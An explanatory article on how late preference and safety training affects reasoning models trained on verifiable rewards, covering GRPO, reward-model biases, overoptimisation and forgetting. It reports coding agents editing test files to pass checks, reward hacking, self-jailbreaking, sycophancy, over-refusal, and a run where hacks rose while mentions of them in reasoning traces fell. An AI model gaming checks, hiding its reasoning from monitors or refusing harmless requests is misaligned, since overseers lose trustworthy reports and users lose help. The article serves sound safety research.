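# How late preference and safety training affects reasoning learned from verifiable rewards

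## Two kinds of reward and why preference training often comes last

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are the best-known early examples. Developers train these models on two kinds of score. A program produces the first by checking the answer, for instance by comparing a number with an answer key or running code against tests. A second model produces the other by predicting which answer people would prefer, and those preferences usually include some about safety. Many developers apply the preference score last. Researchers suspect that this late stage has side effects. It may weaken the model's reasoning somewhat, make its wrong answers more convincing, or change how much it hedges and refuses.

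### The stages of training

A network is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. It then learns to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that both stages reinforce every token of their data equally.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Reasoning models commonly go through this twice, once with each kind of score. Each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

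Researchers still disagree about how much the checked-answer stage adds. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares a small Qwen model before and after this training. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model used 15.6 distinct openings on average across 16 responses, while the trained model used 3.2. So part of the gain may come from the model settling on a good habit it already had. If so, a later stage could lower scores by disturbing that habit without removing the underlying ability.

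### A maths problem and a medical question

A model might be asked how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 19 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 46. A program compares the model's final number with 46 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A solution that counts the 6 shared numbers twice reaches 52 and gets 0, even if it is well written. This is a verifiable reward, which Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, define as the output of "a simple deterministic function" and not of a large model.

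The check covers only the final number. A trace that reaches 46 through two errors that cancel earns full reward, and so does one that no human could follow. In programming, passing the check can be very different from doing the job. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports how often agents took shortcuts before its developers added defences: 4.6 to 20.5% read the project's version history, and 2.4 to 19.4% edited the test files.

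The question "How much paracetamol is dangerous for an adult?" has no answer key. It might come from a parent who has just found an open packet, a nursing student, or someone thinking of suicide. A program could check whether the reply is a refusal, but somebody would first have to decide whether a refusal is right, which is the hard part. The model might refuse flatly, give only a figure, or give the figure with a warning that symptoms can come late and the phone numbers of a poison line and a crisis line. Most people would probably rank the last reply highest. A preference reward turns such rankings into a number.

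The same preference reward can also score the maths problem, but without an answer key. The score depends on what raters preferred in earlier comparisons. Suppose one solution reaches the correct answer, 46, in two lines, and another reaches 52 but is neatly laid out under headings. If those raters did not check the arithmetic, the second solution may score higher.

### From comparisons to a score

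The model that produces the preference reward is called a reward model. In the usual recipe, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues describe it, people rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and developers break each ranking into pairs. They then fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1952 method for turning paired comparisons into scores:

P(a beats b | x) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

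Here x is the prompt, a and b are two answers to it, and r(x, a) is the score the reward model gives to answer a. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers a to b. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the careful paracetamol answer scores one point higher than the flat refusal, the formula predicts that 73% of raters prefer it. If it scores three points higher, the prediction is 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it so that the formula assigns the highest possible probability to the choices raters actually made.

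Only differences enter the formula. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes nothing, so no point on the scale stands for "correct". The labels are noisy as well: in an early Anthropic study that Wang, Ramnath and colleagues summarise, crowdworkers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation or DPO, trains the language model on the same pairs without a separate reward model.)

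### What the training maximises

Both kinds of reward fit into one objective, "expected reward minus a coefficient times KL divergence":

J = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

π is the model being trained, and π(y | x) is the probability that it writes answer y to prompt x. E is the average over prompts from the training set and over the answers that π writes to them, and r is the reward, from a checker or a reward model. The reference model π_ref is a frozen earlier checkpoint. KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, as the average of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over the answers that π writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows without limit as π starts to write answers that π_ref would almost never write. The coefficient β, zero or more, sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

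Developers compute the penalty on the prompts in the training set, so a run on maths problems penalises drift on maths problems but does not directly penalise drift on the paracetamol question. Some developers drop the penalty altogether, including the teams behind the open models OLMo 3 and Magistral.

The usual algorithm for verifiable rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO; *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the de facto choice. For each prompt the model writes a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, and each answer i gets an "advantage":

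A_i = (r_i − m) / s

where m is the mean of the G rewards and s is their standard deviation. A positive advantage makes an answer likelier and a negative one makes it less likely. Say the model tries the divisibility problem eight times and gets 46 twice. Then m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward teaches nothing. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a muddled step inside a correct solution gets the same push as the good steps around it.

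GRPO can also use preference scores, but dividing by s then inflates small differences between them. Eight paracetamol answers whose scores differ by hundredths of a point get advantages as large as those that separate right from wrong in the maths problem, so noise in the reward model can drive a full-sized update. OLMo 3's developers leave the division out, partly for this reason.

### Why preferences come last

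Preference training often comes last partly because developers are cautious about the reward model. During long training, a model tends to find answers that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek's developers kept learned rewards out of R1's main reasoning run and added them only at the end. Developers can choose a different order, though, and OLMo 3 goes through preference training before training on verifiable rewards.

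The other reason to put preference training last is to repair any damage that reasoning training has done to safety. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes the problem as restoring safety to reasoning models without losing the problem-solving ability they have gained. This assumes that reasoning training damages safety, and the evidence for that is strong for some training methods and much weaker for others.

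Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning models with the chat models they were built on. Their preprint covers models from 7 to 671 billion parameters, and the version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026 covers 7 to 32 billion. They tested general knowledge, instruction-following and safety, and used GPT-4o to judge whether replies to harmful requests were refusals. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct refused 95% of the plainly harmful requests in the StrongReject test, while two reasoning models built on it, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker-32B, refused 49% and 46%. On IFEval, which checks whether replies follow explicit format instructions, s1.1-32B scored 37, compared with 77 for the chat model. The damage varied considerably. A reasoning version of Llama-3.3-70B still refused 89% of the StrongReject requests, down from 96%, and it resisted disguised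 requests slightly better than the chat model it was built on.

All of these before-and-after pairs come from distillation, in which developers fine-tuned a chat model on traces from a stronger model, so none of them isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Two models in the study, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, did learn by large-scale reinforcement learning, but their developers had released no intermediate checkpoints. The finished models both refused about 95% of the StrongReject requests, but we can infer little from that about how they behaved partway through training.

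Part of the problem seems to come from the reasoning trace itself. When Zhao and colleagues made OpenThinker-32B answer without a trace, refusals rose from 46% to 89%, though its score on a general knowledge test fell from 58 to 44. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that prompting standard models to reason longer, without retraining, also lowered their safety under attack.

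Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, examined those traces. Models that gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongReject prompts did so for 60 to 95% after training on harmless maths or code. In a sizeable share of the failures, the trace contained an innocent excuse, such as research or fiction, that the user had never offered. More than 85% of those traces also contained a statement that the request was harmful. This looks unlike ordinary forgetting, in which a later training stage overwrites an earlier skill. Mixing as few as 50 safety examples into the reasoning data raised refusals above 95% with no measured loss in reasoning. The rates of harmful answers call for some caution because Yong and Bach used a low threshold, counting an answer as harmful if it scored 2 or more on a scale of 1 to 5.

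*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a later and broader audit, compared instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with reasoning models from three training routes: supervised training on traces, GRPO, and distillation from a stronger teacher. These are some of its averages, in per cent.

| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Supervised | GRPO | Distilled |
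|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Refusals of ordinary ethics questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |
| Refusals of questions about events after the training data ends | 24.5 | 77.4 | 16.7 | 8.2 |

The GRPO and distilled models refused more of the ordinary ethics questions, which they should have answered, and fewer of the questions about later events, which they should have declined. The supervised models refused most questions of both kinds, but this looks more like a general failure than caution, because they also answered almost no factual questions correctly.

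Kini and colleagues also measured KL divergence from the instruction-tuned model, and the models that had drifted furthest tended to behave worst. But they compared released models, not checkpoints from a single run, so their GRPO results don't isolate the effect of GRPO. DeepScaleR, the GRPO model in their drift measurements, began as a distilled DeepSeek model. On the neutral toxicity prompts, its divergence was 346, against 357 for the distilled model of the same size, so most of its drift may well predate GRPO. The same goes for Nemotron, one of the models Yong and Bach list as trained by reinforcement learning alone.

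By contrast, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on verifiable rewards doesn't affect safety. Its theory starts from the objective above. At the optimum, the new probability of each line of reasoning is its old probability times e^(g/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where g is the chance that the line leads to a correct answer. Safety on a prompt therefore changes only if the successful lines of reasoning are systematically safer or less safe than the rest, and it stays the same if success and safety are statistically independent.

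The algebra is correct, but it treats each prompt separately, and a real network uses the same weights for the divisibility problem and the paracetamol question. An update on one prompt can therefore change the response to the other, whatever the optimum for each alone. The KL term was also very weak in the paper's own runs. With β at 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter model, the penalty for a divergence of 100 equals a tenth of the reward for one correct answer.

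Their measurements are stronger evidence. Across five sets of harmful prompts, the share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3 percentage points after training on verifiable rewards and rose by 25 after supervised training on traces. These averages include several starting models that had never had chat or safety training. One of them, a maths model, gave harmful answers to 63% of the 1,000 prompts in the largest set, so it had plenty of room to improve. The models most relevant to a repair stage are those that were already fairly safe. One of these, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, went from 9.9% harmful answers on the largest set to 15.7% after training on verifiable rewards. That rise is well outside the sampling error, though the four smaller sets showed little change. Supervised training raised the same starting model's share on the largest set to 27.5% in one case and 50.3% in another.

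Imitating reasoning traces seems to seriously weaken a model's refusals. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards seems to do less harm, perhaps a few points for a chat model after a modest run. Large developers normally use much longer runs, and there is little public evidence on those. In *Safety Tax* (2025), reasoning models also gave more harmful answers than their base model before any safety training, but they too were trained on reasoning data, so the result does not settle how much harm reinforcement learning does. A late preference or safety stage may therefore have much or little to repair, depending on how the model learned to reason.

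### What "safety stage" can mean, and three claims to test

Writers use "safety stage" for at least three kinds of training. Some developers fine-tune the finished reasoning model on examples of refusals, with or without a trace that explains them. Some use reinforcement learning with a preference reward. Others, including the makers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, end with a mixed stage that combines preference rewards and rule-based checks. The differences matter because *Beyond SFT* (2025) finds that supervised safety training degraded reasoning and gave unstable gains in safety, while reinforcement learning avoided both problems. Safety can also be made a verifiable reward. *AlphaAlign* (2025) gives each training prompt a fixed label, safe or unsafe, and rewards the model when its answer fits the label, though whoever labels the paracetamol question must still judge whether it is safe.

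The suspected side effects need separating too, because each calls for its own measurement.

Lost reasoning means lower accuracy on problems with known answers after the late stage than at the checkpoint just before it, with the same prompts and length limit. On the divisibility problem, the model would answer 52 more often than before.

Errors could become more convincing even if accuracy stayed the same. This can be measured by the false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that human evaluators accept as right. For example, the model might answer 52 as often as before, but more evaluators would believe it. The rate needs to be compared with that of the checkpoint just before the late stage, because Wang, Yu and colleagues note that the structure and apparent logic of reasoning models' false statements can already make them look more credible.

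A change in how much a model hedges can show up in several measurements. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as when a model refuses to answer a nursing student's question about paracetamol. These can change independently. One update could make a model both more confident in its answers and more likely to refuse harmless requests, and a single score for "caution" might show no change.

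## What the preference reward favours once no verifier is checking

Once a model reaches the correct answer, 46, on every attempt at the divisibility problem, a verifiable reward provides no further training signal on that problem. A preference reward still ranks the attempts, because one will be slightly longer, warmer or better laid out than the others, and training pushes the model towards those qualities. This usually improves the answers at first, but it can eventually make them worse even as the preference score keeps rising.

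### Rising scores and falling quality

Researchers call it overoptimisation when the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it stands for peaks and then falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Tracing the whole curve with human raters would be very expensive, because it would require fresh ratings at many points of a training run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and trained a language model to score well with a proxy. They could also compute the gold score at any point in the run.

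For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple formula:

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the current model and the one that entered the stage, and log is the natural logarithm. R is the gain in gold score since the start. The constants a and b depend on the proxy, with a setting how fast quality improves early on and b setting how strongly further training reduces the gain. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

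Take an invented case with a = 1 and b = 0.4.

| d | KL divergence (d²) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The gain peaks where the slope, a − b − b log d, equals zero, which is at d = e^(a/b − 1), or about 4.5. It falls back to zero at d = e^(a/b), or about 12.2, and beyond that the model is worse than when the stage began. A short preference stage gets most of the benefit, because the model reaches four fifths of the maximum gain at a KL divergence of 4, a fifth of the divergence at the peak. A developer who watches only the proxy score will not notice when the gain starts to fall, because in these experiments the proxy score kept growing roughly in proportion to d.

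With a better proxy, the gain peaks at a higher divergence. Larger proxies had a smaller b and almost the same a, and small changes in b have a large effect. In the invented case, lowering b to 0.3 moves the peak to d = 10.3 and raises the gain there from 1.8 to 3.1. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. The size of the language model made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from the training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

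Gao and colleagues found that changing β, the weight on the KL penalty, did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may really have been better in the comparisons, so the proxy scores length highly, and the language model then writes at lengths where more words no longer help. The researchers had seen models do this in other experiments. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent, bell-shaped noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for high noise, but the gold score still rises. When noise makes up half of the proxy's variance, each point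 gained on the proxy raises the gold score by half a point.

These results may not carry over to reasoning. The gold reward in these experiments is itself a model of preferences, so the curves don't measure how many maths problems are answered correctly. If the gold model has learned raters' preference for neatly laid-out wrong answers, the curve won't fall. Accuracy might then drop well before the preference score peaks, or it might not drop. DeepSeek's developers saw reward and coding performance diverge in one run for R1, but we can't estimate how common that is from a synthetic gold score.

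### What later work has confirmed and changed

The same curve appears in methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's choices between answers as the gold standard and found that the formula fit win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fit about as well as the formula. The rise and fall therefore seem to be general, but the formula's logarithm isn't essential to describing them.

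*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) offers a fairly simple explanation for the early part of the curve. It treats the qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve. Picking the best of N draws gains at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations and moves the model by a KL divergence of roughly log N, so the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. With N = 8,192, the divergence is 8 and the gain can't exceed 4 standard deviations.

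But to pick the best answer, the reward model has to recognise it, and what it can recognise depends on how many comparisons it learned from. That sets a second ceiling. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

A developer should therefore let the model drift further only as the logarithm of the amount of preference data grows. Drift beyond that point brings no gain and risks overoptimisation. Extra data also helps little, since a 500-fold increase in the number of comparisons M, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

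Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the value of N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts. With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57%. The first two are therefore hard to tell apart for that proxy, but √(log M) fits better for the larger ones.

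The pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, in repeat tests with noisy labels, about a third of which disagreed with the gold model. Ordinary disagreement among raters seems to mostly average out, but a taste that raters share would not, however many comparisons a developer collected.

These tests selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a language model. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N selection for the same improvement, so the amount of divergence that is safe differs between the two methods.

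Even within reinforcement learning, divergence doesn't reliably predict overoptimisation. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a variant that replaces the usual KL penalty with a reward for varied outputs. Among the small open Pythia models, those with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without an immediate collapse, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at similar divergences. Training with a KL penalty stayed stable at a higher learning rate. The penalty may therefore be more useful than the early-stopping result suggests, at least compared with this alternative.

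Developers can also retrain the reward model on the language model's latest answers, so that its training data includes the kind of text it must score. If they cover the same distance d in k rounds with a new reward model each time, the formula predicts an extra gain of b·d·log k. In the invented case, three rounds would raise the peak gain from 1.8 to 3.8. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the idea with a gold model and found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but improvement began to level off after three. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust choice, though it left less room to optimise. A late preference stage that relies on one fixed reward model lacks this protection.

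### How a slight preference becomes a full-sized update

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can greatly inflate slight differences in score. Suppose four answers to the paracetamol question score 2.00, 2.02, 2.04 and 2.06. Their mean is 2.03 and their standard deviation is 0.022, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12, would give the same advantages.

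A gap of 3 points means that nearly all raters would prefer the best answer to the worst, but with a gap of 0.06, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that only 51.5% would. If all four paracetamol answers give the same sound advice and the last one just has more bullet points, the update still trains the model at full strength to use bullet points.

Leaving out the division restores the proportions, but mainly between prompts. Shrinking every score by the same factor changes little, because Adam, the usual optimiser, adjusts for the overall size of the updates. The division does change the balance between prompts in a batch, giving a prompt whose answers are practically tied as much influence as one with a clear winner. Such near-ties could be common in a late stage, because by then the model's answers to many ordinary questions are all decent.

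The division also weakens the KL penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying a reward by a number has the same effect as dividing β by it. Standard GRPO doesn't divide the penalty, so dividing the paracetamol scores by 0.022 makes the penalty about 45 times weaker relative to the original scores. The penalty is therefore weakest on the prompts where the reward model's scores differ least between responses.

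Even without the division, a faint preference can have a large effect if training runs long enough. At the optimum, training has multiplied the odds of one answer against another by e^(g/β), where g is now the gap between their scores. With a gap of 0.06 and β at 0.02, the factor is e³, or about 20. The reward model rates the two answers almost equally, but the fully trained model's odds of writing the higher-scoring one rather than the other are about 20 times what they were before. Real runs normally stop well short of the optimum, but they move towards it.

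### Measured biases in reward models

The best-known bias is towards length, and it has become less straightforward. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length (both averaged under 185 words) and a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. They counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, with and without the padding.

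An older model built on DeBERTa showed the familiar bias towards long answers. It did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but favoured the correct one much more often when that one was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this bias, had the opposite one. They penalised padding so heavily that they chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one more often than the reverse.

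The newer bias may be more worrying for reasoning models. A careful solution often needs extra lines, such as the step that subtracts the 6 shared multiples in the divisibility problem. A reward model that penalises length could train a model to leave such lines out. But the test used padding, so it doesn't show how these reward models score extra lines with real content.

It is also hard to remove a reward's bias toward length without side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps against one of the leading reward models, and in some runs subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so a developer who checked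 only MMLU would have missed the loss of accuracy.

They call this bias substitution. Length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together in the answers people like, so when a developer penalises one of them, training can shift the model towards another. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a bias was removed or displaced, because the displacement appears only in what the newly trained model writes. They reviewed 30 published remedies, and none came with the evidence needed to distinguish the two.

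In the runs without a length penalty, confidence and accuracy both stayed at their starting levels, so 600 steps of training on a preference reward did no measurable harm on these two tests. This result comes from only one small chat model and one reward model, but it is evidence against the idea that preference training always damages accuracy.

Layout can earn reward too. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats the number of paragraph breaks as a bias, alongside length and three other features of style. Such features are easy for a model to change. Adding headings to every answer takes a few predictable tokens, whereas getting more divisibility problems right takes better reasoning throughout. In the 2024 work on direct alignment methods, smaller models and models with a tighter KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. A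 strong KL penalty could therefore encourage stylistic changes, because it limits how far the model can move and such changes may be the best way to raise reward within that limit.

Reward models also favour confident wording. When Fein and colleagues put a phrase of doubt before the correct answer, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They greatly reduced the biases for length and confidence by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activations. A preference for the writing style of particular language models resisted this treatment, as did sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user.

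Sycophancy matters for reasoning because a user's suggestion can be wrong. If someone writes "I think it's 52" under the divisibility problem, a model can't both agree and be correct. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) took a set of prompts that each contained a mistaken belief and sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt. It then counted the prompts on which public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. The share was similar across several benchmarks and types of reward model, so the problem doesn't seem to come from one faulty reward model.

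Written instructions to the judge may not remove the bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Google's Gemma model choose between answers guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. They then fitted a reward to those choices as a weighted sum of named qualities. Sycophancy got a positive weight, meaning the judge's choices favoured it despite the instructions. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could change it to penalise sycophancy, which made three models less sensitive to the user's stated opinion.

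### How pressure on answers reaches the reasoning trace

Many recipes apply the preference reward only to the final answer. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade, for example, the reward model scores only the final summary. Training still changes the reasoning trace, because GRPO gives the trace's tokens the same advantage as the answer's tokens.

Suppose a reward model gives each answer to the divisibility problem a base score of 0.9, then adds 0.1 if the answer is correct and 0.3 if it has headings. The model being trained makes four attempts.

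| What the trace does | Final answer | Advantage from a verifier | Preference score | Advantage from the preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches the overlap | 46, plain | +1 | 1.0 | −0.63 |
| Catches the overlap, plans headings | 46, headings | +1 | 1.3 | +1.26 |
| Misses the overlap | 52, plain | −1 | 0.9 | −1.26 |
| Misses the overlap, plans headings | 52, headings | −1 | 1.2 | +0.63 |

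Training with a verifier strengthens both traces in which the model notices the overlap. Training on the preference score instead strengthens both traces in which the model plans headings, including one that counts the shared numbers twice, and weakens a correct trace that led to a plain answer. The reward model does give credit for correctness in this example, but averaged over the four attempts, noticing the overlap raises the score only a third as much as planning the layout.

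Preference training could make reasoning traces shorter or longer. Training on verifiable rewards reinforces long checks because they turn wrong answers into right ones. If a reward model scores right and wrong answers almost the same, checking is reinforced less, and the model may do less of it. Traces could instead grow if drafting and polishing the answer beforehand makes it more appealing. Their content would also shift from working out the problem towards planning how the reply will look.

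The other route is through the model's weights. The trace and the answer largely share them, so a habit learned in one can appear in the other. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) raises this as a risk, not an experimental finding: training final outputs to look good to a preference model could put some pressure on the reasoning that leads up to them. For example, a model that learns to sound assured in its answers might also write fewer doubts in its traces. The trace would be more pleasant to read but show less of how the model reached its answer.

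There is better evidence about rewards that take the trace as input. A passage from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run with such a reward. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward did not take the trace as input, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

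That second run more closely matches a stage that scores only answers. Its result is reassuring because any indirect pressure on the trace was too weak to change how often the model mentioned hacking. But the run was small, and mentions of hacking are a narrow measure, since the length of the traces or the amount of checking in them could have changed without affecting that measure.

Direct pressure on reasoning traces doesn't always do visible harm either. OpenAI disclosed that it accidentally graded traces while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and found no clear loss in how well the traces revealed what the models were doing. It couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still aims to keep traces out of the reward. In an outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judged that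 the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The effect probably depends on how much of the reward came from the trace and for how long.

Studies of reinforcement learning in general have reached different conclusions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale of leading models caused no apparent loss of monitorability, meaning how much an observer can learn about a model's behaviour. It also found that longer traces were easier to monitor. If that holds, a preference stage that shortened traces could make them less informative even if it did not change their style.

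A later study, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), is less optimistic. It looks at two indirect signs of monitorability: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its trace contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace. The researchers call both signs imperfect but conclude that traces will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

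The finding on control matters here because a model that can adjust its trace on request may also adjust it more readily when a reward favours some kinds of trace over others. But in earlier tests by OpenAI on two families of open models, control fell quickly with more post-training (all training after pretraining). The results don't necessarily conflict, since the newer finding is only that reinforcement learning can increase control, and training recipes differ. Post-training also includes verifiable rewards, preference rewards and supervised fine-tuning, so control could fall over the whole process but rise during the preference stage.

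## How a late update can damage reasoning already learned

A late training stage can weaken a model's arithmetic even if its data contain no arithmetic, because the model uses the same weights for every task. The damage depends on how far and in which direction the weights move, and training methods differ greatly in both.

### Slope and curvature

Let L(w) be a model's loss on reasoning problems when its weights are w, with a lower loss meaning better reasoning. If a later stage changes the weights by a small amount Δ, a second-order expansion gives the change in that loss:

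L(w + Δ) − L(w) ≈ g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient, or how steeply the reasoning loss changes as each weight changes. H is the Hessian, or curvature, which is how fast those slopes change as the weights move.

If the late stage takes a step of size η down the gradient s of its own loss, then Δ = −ηs and the slope term g·Δ equals −η(g·s). Reasoning improves slightly when the gradients g and s point broadly the same way, and gets worse when they oppose each other.

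At a minimum of the reasoning loss, the gradient g is zero and only the curvature term remains. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) use this in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* to show that forgetting is at most about ½λ‖Δ‖², where λ is the largest curvature in any direction and ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights move.

A model with two weights, x and y, might have a reasoning loss of 0.5(4x² + 0.1y²), which is lowest when both are zero. From there, a step of 0.1 along x raises the loss by 0.5 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.02. A step of the same length along y raises it by 0.0005, 40 times less. The upper limit on the increase is 0.02 in both cases, so it greatly overstates the damage along y. Mirzadeh and colleagues expect the limit to be loose for large networks too, because a step through a space with very many dimensions is unlikely to line up with the steepest direction.

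If reasoning training stops slightly short of the minimum, at x = 0.05, the slope is 0.2. A further step of 0.1 along x then raises the loss by 0.04, twice as much as the same step from the minimum. A step of 0.05 in the opposite direction reaches the minimum and lowers the loss by 0.005, so a late stage can also improve reasoning by chance.

Real reasoning models probably fall between these cases. The slope is zero on a problem that the model always solves, because the expected reward is already at its maximum. There is usually still a slope on problems that it solves half the time, and developers normally stop training with many of these left. In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) measured both terms in small image classifiers that forgot slowly. The slope term made up 25 to 35% of the estimated damage when the network had learned the old task to at least 97% accuracy,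 but 57% when it had reached only 78%.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence on the slope term in reasoning models. It trains on safety and reasoning together and removes the part of each safety gradient that opposes the reasoning gradient. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% on the maths test MATH-500 with this correction and 90.6% without it. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, the model scored 39.8% before any safety training, 33.7% after it with the correction and 32.5% without. Curvature could explain the loss that remained with the correction, but so could chance, because the LiveCodeBench scores fit a test of 166 problems, where a six-point loss is ten problems. The maths difference is also small enough to be noise.

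Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the curvature term more directly in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned 60-million-parameter language models on code and compared the predicted rise in the old loss with the actual rise. The prediction was usually too high and became less accurate as the fine-tuning steps grew larger, so it works better as a rough ceiling than as a forecast. They also gave a 1-billion-parameter model a short phase of training that favours flat regions of the loss. It began with a slightly lower benchmark score than a model given the standard phase, but forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on maths. They didn't test reinforcement learning or preference training.

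Curvature might also help explain why the order of stages matters. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) suggests it as a reason models may forget more when safety tuning comes before capability tuning than when it comes after. If that holds for reasoning models, safety tuning does less damage when it comes last.

### Why a model's own answers do less damage

Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model on examples it didn't write, whereas reinforcement learning is normally on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has just written.

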